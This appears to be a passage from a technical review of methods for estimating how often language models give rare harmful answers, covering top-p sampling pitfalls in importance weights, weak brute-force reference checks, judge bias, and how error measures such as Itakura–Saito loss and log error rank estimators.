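Even when an interface provides token probabilities, they may not be the ones the product uses. Many products sample only from the most likely tokens, such as the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 95%, and rescale the probabilities of those tokens to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives harmful answers only after a particular opening word, which has probability 0.001, and this sampling rule excludes that word. The product then never gives a harmful answer, but an estimate based on the raw probabilities could be as high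 as 1 in 1,000.

Rescaling the probabilities of the retained tokens also introduces error. It makes each of these tokens up to 1/0.95 times as likely, so a 100-token response can become up to 169 times as likely. This factor differs between responses, so dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't cancel it.

The opposite mistake is to use such a setting for the proposal when the target has none. Each step may then remove up to 5% of the probability, so after 100 tokens the responses that the proposal can still produce may account for as little as 0.6% of the target's probability. The coverage condition fails, and the weights can't be used to detect this because the removed tokens never appear in the samples. The simplest precaution is to turn these settings off for the proposal and apply the product's exact settings when computing the target's probabilities. Approximate weights were good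 enough to recover programs from examples in Chan and Cotterell's experiments, but those experiments did not measure a rate.

### Weak references and accuracy measures

Most studies check their estimates against a brute-force reference, usually 10,000 plain samples per prompt. That is too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000. If one of the 10,000 responses is harmful, the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so two estimates that differ by a factor of 200 could both fall inside it. With ten harmful responses, the interval runs from roughly 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540, and its ends still differ by almost a factor of four.

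Checking an estimate against a reference rate from plain samples also tests only part of the procedure. The plain samples normally use the same prompt and judge as the estimate, so a judge that inflates the rate 11-fold inflates both, and they still agree. Deployment simulation is one of the few methods whose forecasts researchers have compared with real use, and even there the same graders labelled both the simulated and the real data. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing events that need no judge, but such events matter less in practice. Nobody yet has a precise reference for a realistic behaviour with a rate of 1 in a billion.

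How good a method looks also depends on how its errors are scored. Three measures are common for a single estimate p̂ of a true rate p: the Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used for rare inputs; the squared relative error, (p̂/p − 1)²; and the number of orders of magnitude between p̂ and p, called the log error, which Yang and colleagues use.

| Estimate divided by true rate | Itakura–Saito loss | Squared relative error | Log error |
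|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 94 | 0.98 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 81 | 1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9,801 | 2 |

The Itakura–Saito loss penalizes overestimates less than underestimates. Wu and Hilton chose it because it depends only on the ratio of the estimated rate to the true rate, and because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who is unsure of the rate does best by reporting its expected value. They report that the methods ranked much the same under squared log error.

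Squared relative error has the opposite weakness. A method that always returns zero has an error of 1, which is lower than the average error of 8.1 for a method that is right nine times out of ten and ten times too high on the tenth. The average over runs, called the relative mean squared error, is also hard to measure because it may depend mainly on a few huge overestimates that do not occur in a test of 100 runs.

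Yang and colleagues therefore report the 95th percentile of the log error over many runs. This measure treats tenfold overestimates and tenfold underestimates as equally large errors, but it ignores the worst 5% of runs. In the example with the tampered model and the imperfect judge, just under 5% of the estimates were about 200 times too high, so this measure would have missed them.

The 95th percentile of the log error can even improve when a method gets less data. In the earlier example with two bad responses, A and B, the proposal rarely produces B. With 100 samples per run, B appears in about 10% of runs and makes the estimate 5.5 times too high, so the 95th percentile is 0.74. With 40 samples, B appears in 4% of runs and makes the estimate 13 times too high, but those runs are now too rare to affect the percentile. It drops to about 0.5, even though the true relative mean squared error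 rises from 2.5 to about 6. A test with ten runs of 40 samples would probably miss these large errors too, since two in three such tests contain no B.
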